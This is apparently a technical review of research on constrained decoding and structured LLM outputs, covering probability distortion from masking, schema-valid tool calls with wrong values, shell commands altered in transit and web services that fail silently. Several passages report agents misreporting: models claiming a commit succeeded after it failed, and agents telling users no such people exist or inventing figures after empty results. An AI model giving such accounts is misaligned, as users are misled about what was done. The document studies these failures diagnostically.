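Let aₜ be the permitted mass at step t, the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by aₜ. If P(s) is the model's original probability for a finished string s, its probability under masking is

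P(s) / (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

A developer could instead let the model write freely, discard any invalid string and sample again. A valid string s then has probability P(s)/Z, where P(s) is its probability under the unconstrained model and Z is the total probability of all valid strings. Because Z is the same for every string, a string that was three times as likely as another remains three times as likely. Masking changes these ratios because it divides each string's probability by the product, over its steps, of the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens. This raises the probability most for strings that pass through points where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens.

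Resampling until an output is valid takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the probability that the model's output is valid. If 1% of outputs are valid, resampling takes an average of 100 attempts, whereas masking always takes one.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives all 32 five-bit strings the same probability, and that a rule forbids 0 in any string that starts with 1. The rule permits all 16 strings that start with 0, but only one that starts with 1, `11111`. Resampling until the string is valid gives each of these 17 strings a probability of 1/17.

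Masking permits both bits at the first step, so the model writes 1 half the time. After a 1, it permits only 1, so half the strings the model writes are `11111`. In the formula, the permitted mass for `11111` is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four. The product is 1/16, and dividing the string's original probability by it gives (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. For a string that starts with 0, every permitted mass is 1, so its probability stays at 1/32. Özgü and colleagues use the same example with 0 and 1 swapped.

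The second example shows how this can turn an error that Python would report into one that it would not. Suppose that a programmer wants to remove the spaces from the left end of a string. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to `strip_left`, which does not exist, 0.3 to `lstrip`, which is the right function, and 0.1 to `strip`, which removes the spaces from both ends. Suppose also that `strip_left` and `strip` share their first token, `strip`, and that `lstrip` begins with a different one.

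The checker must permit `strip` as a first token because a real function's name begins with it. The model writes that token with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The checker then forbids `_left`, so the name must end there. The model gave that ending a probability of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. Dividing the original probability of the complete name `strip`, 0.1, by 1/7 gives its probability under constrained decoding, 0.7.

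| Method | `lstrip` (right) | `strip` (wrong but runs) | `strip_left` (does not exist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Resampling | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Masking | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |

Masking has moved all the probability of the invented function to a real function that does something else, without making the right answer any more likely. Python will run the real function without an error.

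*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, replaced its function `matrix_rank` with `linalg.matrix_rank`. A model completing a call for PyTorch 2.0 gave the old name a probability of 57.44%, the new one 19.21% and `matrix_power`, which raises a matrix to a power, only 0.20%. Masking raised `matrix_power` to 57.70%, but the correct name only to 20.12%. The model could still begin with `matrix`, but after `matrix_` it gave 99.59% to `rank`, which was forbidden. With `rank` masked, most of the remaining probability went to `power`.

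### Correcting the distortion

An exact correction would multiply the probability of each permitted token by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints, would finish with an accepted string. In the five-bit example, that chance is 1 after a 0 and 1/16 after a 1. The first bit is then 0 with probability 16/17 instead of 1/2, which makes all 17 strings equally likely. For most grammars, there are too many possible continuations to compute these chances exactly, so the available methods estimate them.

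Grammar-aligned decoding, which Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses an algorithm called ASAp that records dead ends and makes the model less likely to enter them in later samples. This takes many samples for the same problem. Özgü and colleagues stopped ASAp after 100 samples for each of 14 small grammars and measured its distance from the resampling probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.35 for ASAp and 0.16 for plain masking, so with 100 samples the correction increased the distortion on average.

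Their own method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. For each grammar, they had a model write 1,000 strings without constraints and recorded whether each finished string was valid. They then trained a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's state, the unfinished symbol and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction. A simple version reduced the average divergence to 0.04, beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and ran about as fast. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking remained the best method for one of them.

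A lower divergence means the outputs are closer to what the model would have written by resampling, but not necessarily that more of them are correct. Özgü and colleagues did not measure correctness.

AdapTrack corrects the probabilities within a single output by backtracking. Whenever it finds forbidden next tokens, it lowers its estimate of how promising each earlier choice was, then randomly keeps or discards each of those choices. In the PyTorch case, finding that `rank` is forbidden reduces the proper probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise starts again with another token.

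Li and colleagues tested this mainly on 419 TensorFlow 1 functions that TensorFlow 2 still offers under longer names. The checker had the list of names for the version the programmer was using, but the model had no information about which version that was. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B when it always took the most likely token.

| Task | No constraints | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
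| TensorFlow functions, version 1 names | 61.6% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| The same functions, version 2 names | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Calls from real programs on GitHub | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

The gain is largest for the version 2 names, where the model's first choice is usually forbidden but its next choice is often right. AdapTrack needed about 60% more calls to the model than masking with the version 2 names, and about 20% more with the version 1 names. Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack gives the right relative probabilities to the strings it has explored. Branches it has not explored may still contain dead ends, so the correction is not exact.

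### Constraints on types

Most compilation errors in model-written TypeScript are type errors, which a grammar does not check for. In 2025, Mündler and colleagues published a checker that works on unfinished TypeScript programs. It permits a token only if it can find a way to complete the program so that all the types fit.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested this checker with six models on HumanEval and two of them on MBPP. They ran every task ten times at each of three temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. Unconstrained models passed the tests more often in every setting, although in two settings the difference was not statistically significant. At the lowest temperature, the constraints lowered the pass rate on HumanEval by between 2.8 and 10 percentage points, with the largest drop for Qwen2.5 32B,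 from 82.3% to 72.3%.

The main reason is that the checker is incomplete, so it rejects some correct programs. For example, it doesn't support calling a function before the program defines it. In one task, an unconstrained model called `isPalindrome` and defined it later. The checker would have stopped the model after `is`, because no function of that name existed yet. A constrained model instead completed the name as `isNaN`, a standard function that tests for invalid numbers. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the constrained model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

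Without constraints, Gemma-2 2B wrote 4,231 programs on HumanEval that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them (23%). Biagiola and colleagues also trained models to write programs that the checker accepts. This raised Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the retrained model scored 82.0% without constraints.

Li and colleagues used the same checker and got better results. When models took the most likely token each time, masking helped in three of eight comparisons and hurt in five. But with random sampling, masking raised all four models' chances of passing the tests at least once in three attempts, on both sets of tasks. For Qwen2.5 Coder 7B on HumanEval, the chance rose from 63.1% to 70.7%.

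The two studies used different models and handled the checker differently, which could explain the conflict. Li and colleagues fixed several bugs in the checker and restarted generation if it spent more than a minute on one token. Biagiola and colleagues counted a program as a failure if it took more than five minutes or 1,000 tokens. The benefit of type constraints therefore seems to depend heavily on the quality of the checker and on what happens when it gets stuck.

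### A complete grammar and an incomplete one

To isolate the effect of an incomplete checker, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration file format whose grammar they could implement in full. They had models write 100 documents from descriptions, then removed optional features from the grammar one at a time. The table gives the share of documents that matched the reference exactly.

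| Constraint | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors. The largest model made almost none, so the grammar had little to correct.

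When the grammar forbade a space before the equals sign, 97% of the largest model's attempts ran out of time or tokens, even though `a=1` and `a = 1` are equivalent in the format. Models almost always write that space. Forbidding comments changed nothing, because models rarely write them in such documents. A developer who writes a grammar by hand should therefore check that it accepts what the model writes without constraints, including the spacing. Logging the valid outputs that the grammar rejects would reveal the problem before the grammar goes into use.

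### Web requests

A program that uses a web service has to send each request to the right address, with the right method (such as GET or POST) and parameters. Many services describe their valid requests in a machine-readable format called OpenAPI. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that turns these descriptions into constraints on a model's output. Once the model has written the method, it can write only an address that accepts that method, and then only parameters that belong to that address. It cannot end the list of parameters until it has included all the required ones.

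The study tested open-weight models on 395 tasks for four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The model wrote the whole request in the first version of the test, and only the parameters in the second, where it was given the method and address. The "invented" column counts addresses and methods in the first version and parameters in the second. The last column is the difference between the share that ran and the share that was correct.

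| Task | Invented | Ran | Correct | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request, no constraints | 31% | 92% | 13% | 79% |
| Whole request, constrained | 0% | 81% | 28% | 53% |
| Parameters only, no constraints | 39% | 98% | 26% | 72% |
| Parameters only, constrained | 0% | 85% | 57% | 28% |

These averages exclude models that never produced code that ran. With constraints, several of those models did produce such code, so the rows do not all cover the same models.

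The constraints removed every invented address and parameter and roughly doubled the share of correct requests. But about half of the whole requests written under the constraints ran and followed the service's rules, yet did not do what the task required. This standard is strict, because even a harmless extra parameter counts as an error.

The share of code that ran fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. Maninger and colleagues suggest that distorted probabilities may be the cause. On 28 tasks from real programs, the constraints raised average correctness but lowered it for 6 of 23 models when the models wrote the whole request.

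Also adding the service's documentation to the prompt produced the best result for whole requests, 67% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. When the address was already given, documentation lowered average correctness because the models included optional parameters the task did not need.

### Package names

PackMonitor applies masking only where a model writes package names after `pip install` in a block of code. Its list contained the 706,618 names on PyPI at the time. Converting the list into a form the checker can use took more than four seconds, but the program saves the result, which loads in less than a tenth of a second.

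Between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages that five small models recommended without masking did not exist. Masking reduced the rate to zero for all five models but made answers take 7% to 28% longer.

The rate measures only whether a name is on the list. The study did not test whether each package was the one the task needed, and the `strip_left` example shows why that matters. If masking diverts the model from an unregistered name to a real package that begins the same way, `pip` installs that package instead of reporting an error, and the SELFIES decoder hides errors in the same way.

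The permitted mass could restore some of the lost warning. In the `strip_left` example it falls to 1/7 at the second token, which shows that the constraint forbade the model's preferred continuation. A harness could record the lowest value in each package name and, when it is very small, have the model search for the right package instead of installing the one it wrote. None of these studies tested how well this would identify wrong names, but Biagiola and colleagues found that constrained programs which ran out of time were especially unlikely under the model's probabilities. When both methods solved a task, the constrained and unconstrained programs were about equally likely.

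### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

Reddy and colleagues argue that masking makes models worse at reasoning and cite earlier studies that found losses of 10% to 30%. In their example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give the result in a JSON object with a single field, `answer`. Under masking, the model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a draft in ordinary text before the JSON object, it gave the correct answer, 14.

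One proposed remedy is to have the model first write a draft without constraints. A program then adds the draft to the prompt, and masking applies only to the final output. Across six models and four sets of problems, this raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. The table gives the results for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The first column counts correct answers in any format.

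| Model | No masking | Masking | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The prompts behind the first two columns both described the required format. Describing it without masking lowered scores by at most 5.2 points compared with a plain prompt, so Reddy and colleagues conclude that masking itself causes most of the loss. They attribute this to low permitted mass, the total probability the model gives to the tokens the mask allows. For example, a model that would otherwise begin with "Ok" gives little probability to an opening brace, but masking forces it to write one.

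The formula for masking suggests a different explanation. If every accepted string begins with `{"answer": "`, masking divides all their probabilities by the same numbers up to that point, so their relative probabilities do not change. Resampling would have the same effect on those tokens. But the model must now give its answer before working it out in writing. On this view, the harm comes from a format with no room for reasoning, and adding a field for the working before `answer` should prevent much of it. A correction such as AdapTrack would not help, because it only restores the probabilities that resampling would give.

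Both explanations fit the success of drafting, since a draft raises the probability of the permitted tokens and also gives the model room to reason. Separating them would require testing a format that has space for reasoning, both with and without masking. Lack of room cannot fully explain the lower scores either, because Qwen2.5 7B with a draft still scored 18 points lower than without masking. It seems to have lost some correct answers while putting them into the required format. Many answers in MATH500 are formulas, which may be harder to write in JSON than whole numbers.

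The same study also found evidence in favour of masking. The first column of the table includes answers that a program could not have read, but in a comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Reddy and colleagues counted an answer only if it was both correct and valid. They compared masking with two kinds of prompt that only asked for the format. Masking did better than both prompts for four of the six models. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 80.9% with masking and at most 76.8% with a prompt. Qwen2.5 14B, which was better at following the format without masking, scored 86.4% with masking and 91.1% with a prompt.

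All six models date from 2024 and are much smaller than today's leading models. Many newer models reason at length before their final output. If the constraints apply only to that output, the reasoning serves much the same purpose as a draft. A developer can check this by running the same questions with and without the constraints and counting correct answers rather than valid ones.

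## Tool calls that pass the schema and still ask for the wrong thing

Constrained decoding can make every finished tool call follow its schema, but the values in the call can still be wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested models as ordering agents for a restaurant. One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, put avocado on both. In simplified form, it wrote:

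```json
{"status": "accepted",
 "items": [{"item": "vegan bowl",
            "quantity": 2,
            "additions": ["avocado"]}]}
```

This order is well-formed, valid and existing, but it fails the fourth test because it is not what the customer intended. The quantity on this line should be 1, with a second line for a plain bowl. The total number of bowls is correct, so a program that compared only the totals would also miss the error.

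### Wrong values in valid JSON

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models fill a valid structure with wrong values. Each of its 5,324 records contains a source text, a question and a schema, and the model must answer in JSON. The sources are 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 documents and 115 meetings. It provides the documents and meetings as text, so the scores do not depend on how well the models read images or understand speech.

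Singh and colleagues tested 21 models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The main score is the share of values that exactly match the reference answer. If an answer breaks the schema, all its values count as wrong.

On the Wikipedia passages, the median model followed the schema in 97.5% of its answers. Sixteen models exceeded 97%, yet each got 17% to 25% of its values wrong. The paper gives this range as 17% to 31%, but the 31% is from GPT-OSS-20B, which followed the schema in only 85.8% of its answers.

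A validator catches wrong values only in answers that break the schema. The share of all wrong values that it catches is (1 − v) / (1 − a), the same formula as for SMILES strings, where v is here the share of answers that follow the schema and a is the share of correct values.

| Model | Followed the schema | Values correct | Whole answer correct | Wrong values a validator reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
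| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% | 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% | 46% |

Some of these errors are only differences in wording. Exact matching rejects "First of December" for "December 1st", and "United States" for "American" as a director's nationality. A softer score, which gives partial credit for shared words, raises GPT-5.4 from 82.5% to 88.7%, but it is too generous to some real errors. In one meeting, a product's target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model wrote "25 to 35", which would still earn more than half the credit.

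Accuracy was much lower on the meeting transcripts, where the best model got 23.7% of the values right. The transcripts are about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages, and their answers often contain phrases that a model could word in several ways.

Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the meetings with providers enforcing the schema. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of answers that followed the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, while the share of correct values rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on both measures with enforcement.

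### Orders that an agent should not accept

A wrong value matters more when a program acts on it. Li's benchmark has 300 orders to a restaurant with a seven-item menu, including orders that conflict with an allergy or ask for something the restaurant doesn't sell. The model must accept the order, ask for clarification, or reject it on safety grounds. Each of four open-weight models handled every order twice. The prompt contained the schema both times, but the provider enforced it only the second time.

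An order was fully correct only if the decision, the items and their details, and the customer's stated allergies and diet all matched the reference. Li separately counted unsafe acceptances, in which the model accepted an order that broke a dietary restriction or included something unavailable.

| Model | Schema enforced | Schema-valid | Fully correct | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
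| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema made all of Llama's orders valid, but the increase in fully correct orders was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma wrote 300 valid orders, of which six were correct. Enforcement reduced unsafe acceptances for both models by more than chance would explain. The other two models already wrote valid orders every time, so enforcement changed little.

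GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest model, rarely made the wrong decision about whether to accept, reject or ask. With the schema enforced, it failed on 56 orders, and in 52 of those the decision was right but the details were wrong.

Listing each item's permitted additions in the schema could catch some of the unsafe acceptances, such as a burger with pineapple, which Qwen accepted although pineapple is not on the menu. Checking the list after generation would be safer than masking, which might make the model choose another topping, as in the `strip_left` example.

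Another customer wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries, and Qwen accepted that too. A program could compare the ingredients with the allergies recorded in the order, but the same model records those allergies. Across the four models, 4.7% of the orders written under the enforced schema had an error in the recorded allergies.

Li recommends checking every order against the menu and the safety rules, and asking the customer when a safety check fails instead of letting a program repair the order. These checks would not catch the extra avocado, because two bowls with avocado is a valid order, but reading the order back to the customer might.

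### The right tool with the wrong target

An agent can also choose the right tool and use it on the wrong person or record. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave five models 60 tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the contacts included more than one Alex. The models never chose the wrong tool, but when they had to act without asking a question, they acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs.

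The test deliberately included ambiguous requests, so these rates do not predict how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. On the unambiguous tasks, the agents made no such errors. Five tasks had no single correct target, so any action on them counted as an error.

Babu and Indukuri also tested a rule that let an agent act only if one candidate clearly stood out. Under this rule, the agents never acted on the wrong target or asked an unnecessary question on an unambiguous task. But they completed only 31.7% of tasks correctly, down from 74.0%, because they also stopped to ask in many cases where they would have chosen correctly. The rule makes more sense for deleting a record than for opening one.

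Agents rarely notice a wrong value once a tool has accepted it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted the first tool call in a task and replaced one value with another that the schema allowed, for example changing London to Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered run had no rejected calls, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agent could have seen that the result was for the wrong city, but it seldom repeated the call with the right city.

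A panel of three language models judged the same answers and estimated the increase at only 2.5 percentage points. The panel compared each answer with a reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which does not contain the correct temperature. Gurram instead recomputed what the tools should have returned. The models in this test are old and the tools were simulated, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. The judges would have the same problem with any model's answers, because they had no correct values to compare them against.

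### How a reported error can hide another

Even the errors that a validator reports are easy to miscount. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) studied nine OpenAI and Anthropic models with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a schema. The prompt described the schema, but nothing enforced it during generation. If an output failed validation, the program sent the error message back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed (28.2%).

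That average mostly reflects one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the failures. Without it, the rate is 9.3%. Counting attempts also gives more weight to a model that fails often, because each failure usually leads to another attempt. About 66% of Haiku's attempts failed, but 86% of its runs eventually produced valid output at all three steps of the task.

The most common failure was a code fence, a line of three backticks that chatbots often put before and after code. The validator requires JSON from the first character, so it rejected all 681 fenced outputs. Without the fence, only 327 of them (48.0%) were valid. In the other 354, the text inside the fence also broke a rule, usually a limit on the length of a field.

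In those cases, the error message covered only the JSON parsing error, so the model received no message about the length limit until a later attempt. Haiku ran out of attempts on 24 steps, and all 24 ended with a field that was too long. That field had already been too long in the first attempt, inside the fence. Verma suggests removing the fence before validating the output and writing the error message, but did not test whether this reduces retries.

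Hidden errors can also make a better prompt look worse. When the prompt included examples of correct and incorrect formatting, the share of Haiku's attempts with a fence fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, but reported length errors rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. Including the errors hidden by fences, length errors affected 37.8% of attempts before the change and 36.9% after, so the new prompt had probably just exposed more of them.

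One error label can also cover two causes. Verma's schema checked identifiers against one pattern, which required a lowercase letter at the start and a length of 3 to 31 characters. Pydantic reported a pattern mismatch both for `888_7th_avenue`, which starts with a digit, and for identifiers that were too long. A developer who then allowed digits at the start would fix only the first problem. A separate length limit would give each problem its own error message.

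### Commands that change before they run

A shell command can change between the model that writes it and the program that receives it, but the studies so far treat the two strings as identical. An agent's harness usually passes the command through other software to a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. Each stage may interpret the quotation marks and backslashes again. For example, `console.log("test")` prints the word "test" in JavaScript. If one stage removes the quotation marks, the program receives `console.log(test)`, where `test` is a variable.

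Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex made for six developers on Windows. Rerunning the commands could have caused damage, so the researchers replayed them with a program that only reported the text it received. They then used the receiving program's parser to decide whether each command still had the same meaning, since two texts with different quotation marks can be the same command.

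Of these calls, 426 failed with a parse error in the Bash shell or in Python. In 306 of them (72%), the model had written a valid command, but software that passed it along had altered it, most often by cutting it short. In all 306, the agent received an error message about its own text. The model made the mistake in 84 calls, and the other 36 failed in another program that the command started.

On these Windows machines, pairs of backslashes could merge into single ones on the way to Bash. Of the 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7%) performed the wrong action without reporting an error. For instance, the search pattern `\\.` matches a backslash followed by any character, but merging turns it into `\.`, which matches a full stop. The search then runs normally and returns the wrong lines.

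The shell changed 1,199 calls, about 2.5% of the total and 10.0% of those with features that made them vulnerable, such as long text or backslash pairs. The problem depends on how a harness starts the shell. On Linux, the harnesses that passed the command to Bash as a single argument delivered it unchanged in more than 160,000 calls. Others typed it into an interactive shell, where an exclamation mark can recall earlier commands. Some services also ignore or misread values that arrive intact.

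### When the model gets the blame

An agent's transcript shows the command the model wrote and the resulting error, but not the text the shell received, so anyone who reads only the transcript is likely to blame the model. Yang and colleagues had two people diagnose a sample of failures. The two agreed on the cause of 102, and 56 of those arose on the route between the model and the program. Qwen2.5-72B, using the transcripts, attributed 97 of the 102 (95.1%) to the agent's model. The replay method correctly identified 54 of the 56 route failures and misclassified one other failure as a route failure.

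A developer who makes this mistake may replace a model that works or rewrite a prompt that wasn't causing the problem. The route the calls take to the tools can also change which model looks better. On 135 tasks that required several dependent calls, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more than Hermes-3 70B when the calls went directly to the tools as JSON, but two fewer when they went through PowerShell, a Windows shell.

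The agent can also misjudge the cause. In another test, 13 models each had to save a code change with a message containing quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the command was altered on its way to being run, and only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the model reported success after the task had failed.

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes by running the same model replies to 56 tasks twice, once directly and once through an extra round of shell parsing. The extra round lowered the success rate by 55 to 73 percentage points in all eight configurations. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, fell from 94.6% to 30.4%.

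When the prompt described the extra parsing, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new commands to work around it and succeeded on 91.1% of tasks. Comparing only this figure with 94.6% would therefore understate how much the path matters. Such warnings are not a dependable fix. Two of the eight configurations did not benefit from this one, and in Yang and colleagues' tests a similar warning lowered one older model's score from 50 passes to 36.

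A harness also cannot rely on the exit code, the number a command returns to show whether it succeeded or failed. In *QuoteBench*, between 23% and 47% of the failed commands returned zero, the code for success.

### Delivering the command unchanged

Yang and colleagues' repair, INTACT, sends the command by a route that the faulty stage does not parse, because adding more quotation marks or backslashes often only moves the problem to the next stage that interprets them. For Claude Code's Bash tool, INTACT writes the command to a file and gives the shell a short instruction to run that file. If no safe route exists, it refuses the call and reports what did not run, so the agent learns of an error it might otherwise have missed. It does this for multi-line commands in `cmd.exe`, an older Windows shell that stops reading at the first line break.

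To test the repair, the researchers replayed the recorded actions from failed runs and changed only the path. Of the 173 failures in which the path had altered a call, 137 (79.2%) became successes. None of the 187 failures without an altered call became a success, which is good evidence that the path had caused those 137 failures. Most of the remaining 36 failed at an action that the path had not changed, or because the agent had given up after a misleading error.

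In the developers' daily work, INTACT rerouted all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed, and added about four milliseconds to each call it handled. But it treats the model's call as the standard, so if a model orders two bowls with avocado, INTACT will deliver that order as written even if the user wanted something else.

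## Services that accept a wrong value and report success

Even when a tool call reaches a web service exactly as the model wrote it, the service may not recognise one of its values. In *SilentProbe*, Li and colleagues sent four requests to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. They changed only the seniority and the number of employees at the person's company:

| `seniority` | `employees_range` | Records returned |
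|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

This service uses the term `vp` for vice presidents and expects a comma in a range. All four responses had status code 200, which means success, and none contained an error message.

An agent that writes `vice_president` gets an empty result and could conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. An agent that writes the range with a hyphen gets as many records as it would with no range, which shows that the service ignored the filter. Most of those records are for companies outside the range. A careful agent might question an empty result, but it is less likely to question a long list of real people.

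### Comparing calls that differ in one value

Li and colleagues describe four kinds of silent failure:

- **Empty result:** the service does not recognise a value and returns no records.
- **Dropped filter:** the service ignores a value, as JavaScript's `fetch` ignores an unknown option, and returns what it would have returned without it.
- **Reinterpreted value:** the service takes a value to mean something else and returns different records.
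- **Weakened request:** the agent replaces what the user wanted with the nearest thing that the documentation mentions.

A single response is not enough to detect any of these, so the researchers compared three requests that differed in one parameter. One left the parameter out, one gave it a valid value, and one gave it a variant that a model might plausibly write. For each response, they recorded the number of results and the identity of the first five.

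| Response to the variant | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same as with the valid value | Correct interpretation |
| No records, although the valid value returns some | Empty result |
| Same as without the parameter | Dropped filter |
| Anything else | Reinterpreted value |

The comparison works only if the valid value changes the result, because otherwise a working filter and an ignored one look the same. The researchers excluded 42 of 135 parameters for this reason. Some of these may be filters that the service always ignores, so the method probably undercounts silent failures. It also cannot detect weakened requests, because the service handles those correctly.

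Live databases also change between calls. One request returned 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042. The researchers therefore sent each request twice without the parameter and used the difference to decide how close two counts must be to be treated as equal.

### Rules in the schema and rules in prose

The main test used 219 variants of 71 parameters from 27 vendors. The variants included synonyms, plurals and different separators. When the schema stated a parameter's rule in a form a program can check, every mistake was reported as an error (111 of 111). When only the written description stated the rule, 44 of 61 mistakes failed silently. These figures exclude variants that the service interpreted correctly.

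All the requests went through Monid, a company that offers many data services through one gateway. Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor, so the first figure mostly confirms that a validator enforces the rules it can read and provides little evidence about the vendors. The second figure does describe the vendors, because the validator had no rule to apply and let those requests through.

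Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. Their results favour gateways that check requests against a schema, which is part of what Monid provides. The sample also includes only read-only services that Monid offers and that cost at most two cents per call, so it is not random.

A separate audit, which does not depend on Monid, covered 2,501 public service descriptions with 721,320 parameters. Of these parameters, 7.5% list their permitted values and 15.2% have at least one rule that a program can check. Many of the others, such as a field for a person's name, may not need one. A better sign of a problem is that 40.1% of the descriptions state at least one rule in prose that their schema omits. However, just 0.3% of parameters list their permitted values only in prose, compared with 2.4% for the services on Monid.

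### A vocabulary shown only by example

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models tasks in ordinary English, such as finding information security staff at US companies. The service for these tasks has a `department` parameter, whose description gives only one example value, "executive". The service accepts at least 17 other terms, including `it`, `hr` and `support`. The models never guessed an accepted term, and all 88 attempts returned nothing. The descriptions of two other parameters in the same service list every accepted value, and only 9 of 178 attempts with those parameters failed silently.

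Adding the accepted terms to the schema as an enum reduced failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. A more capable model would probably not have had the same effect, because the terms are arbitrary. The value `vp` works in the first people-search service but returns nothing in this one, which accepts `junior`, `senior` and `executive`.

All 88 failures involve one parameter of one service, and 355 test calls to two other vendors' services produced no empty results. One of those two vendors' services has a language parameter with no documented values, but the models already knew the standard codes, such as `en` and `fr`.

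The other service searches for cars. Its description lists the options for condition as "used or new", although it also accepts `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 calls. The service returned 21 plausible cars, but the agent had dropped the certification requirement. An enum that included `cpo` removed this failure too.

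An enum that lacks the right term can also cause a weakened request. One of the tasks for the `department` parameter was to find engineers, but the accepted terms the researchers found include none for engineering. As in the `strip_left` example, a model that has to choose from the list might pick a real but wrong value, such as `it` or `product`, and get people with other jobs. The test would not count this as a failure, because the call returns records.

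### What agents told the user

To see how silent failures affect users, Li and colleagues let the agents read the responses, try again and write a final answer. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agent tried another search in 11 of these (12%), and none of the new searches found the right records. One agent looking for information security staff tried `information security`, `security` and `cybersecurity`, but the accepted term was `it`, which an agent could not find by trying synonyms.

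In 41% of the 94 runs, the answer was that no such people existed. One model reported that nobody works in engineering at US companies. In 12% of runs, the model invented a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers. Most answers included some hedge, but 28% flatly denied that such people existed. A hedge is better than a flat denial, but it still leaves the user to find the problem with less information than the agent had.

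A harness could test an empty result by resending the request with a nonsense value, such as `zzz`. If the service again reports success and returns no records, it does not reject unknown values, so the original empty result is weak evidence that nothing matches. The study did not test this method.

### Error messages that allow repair

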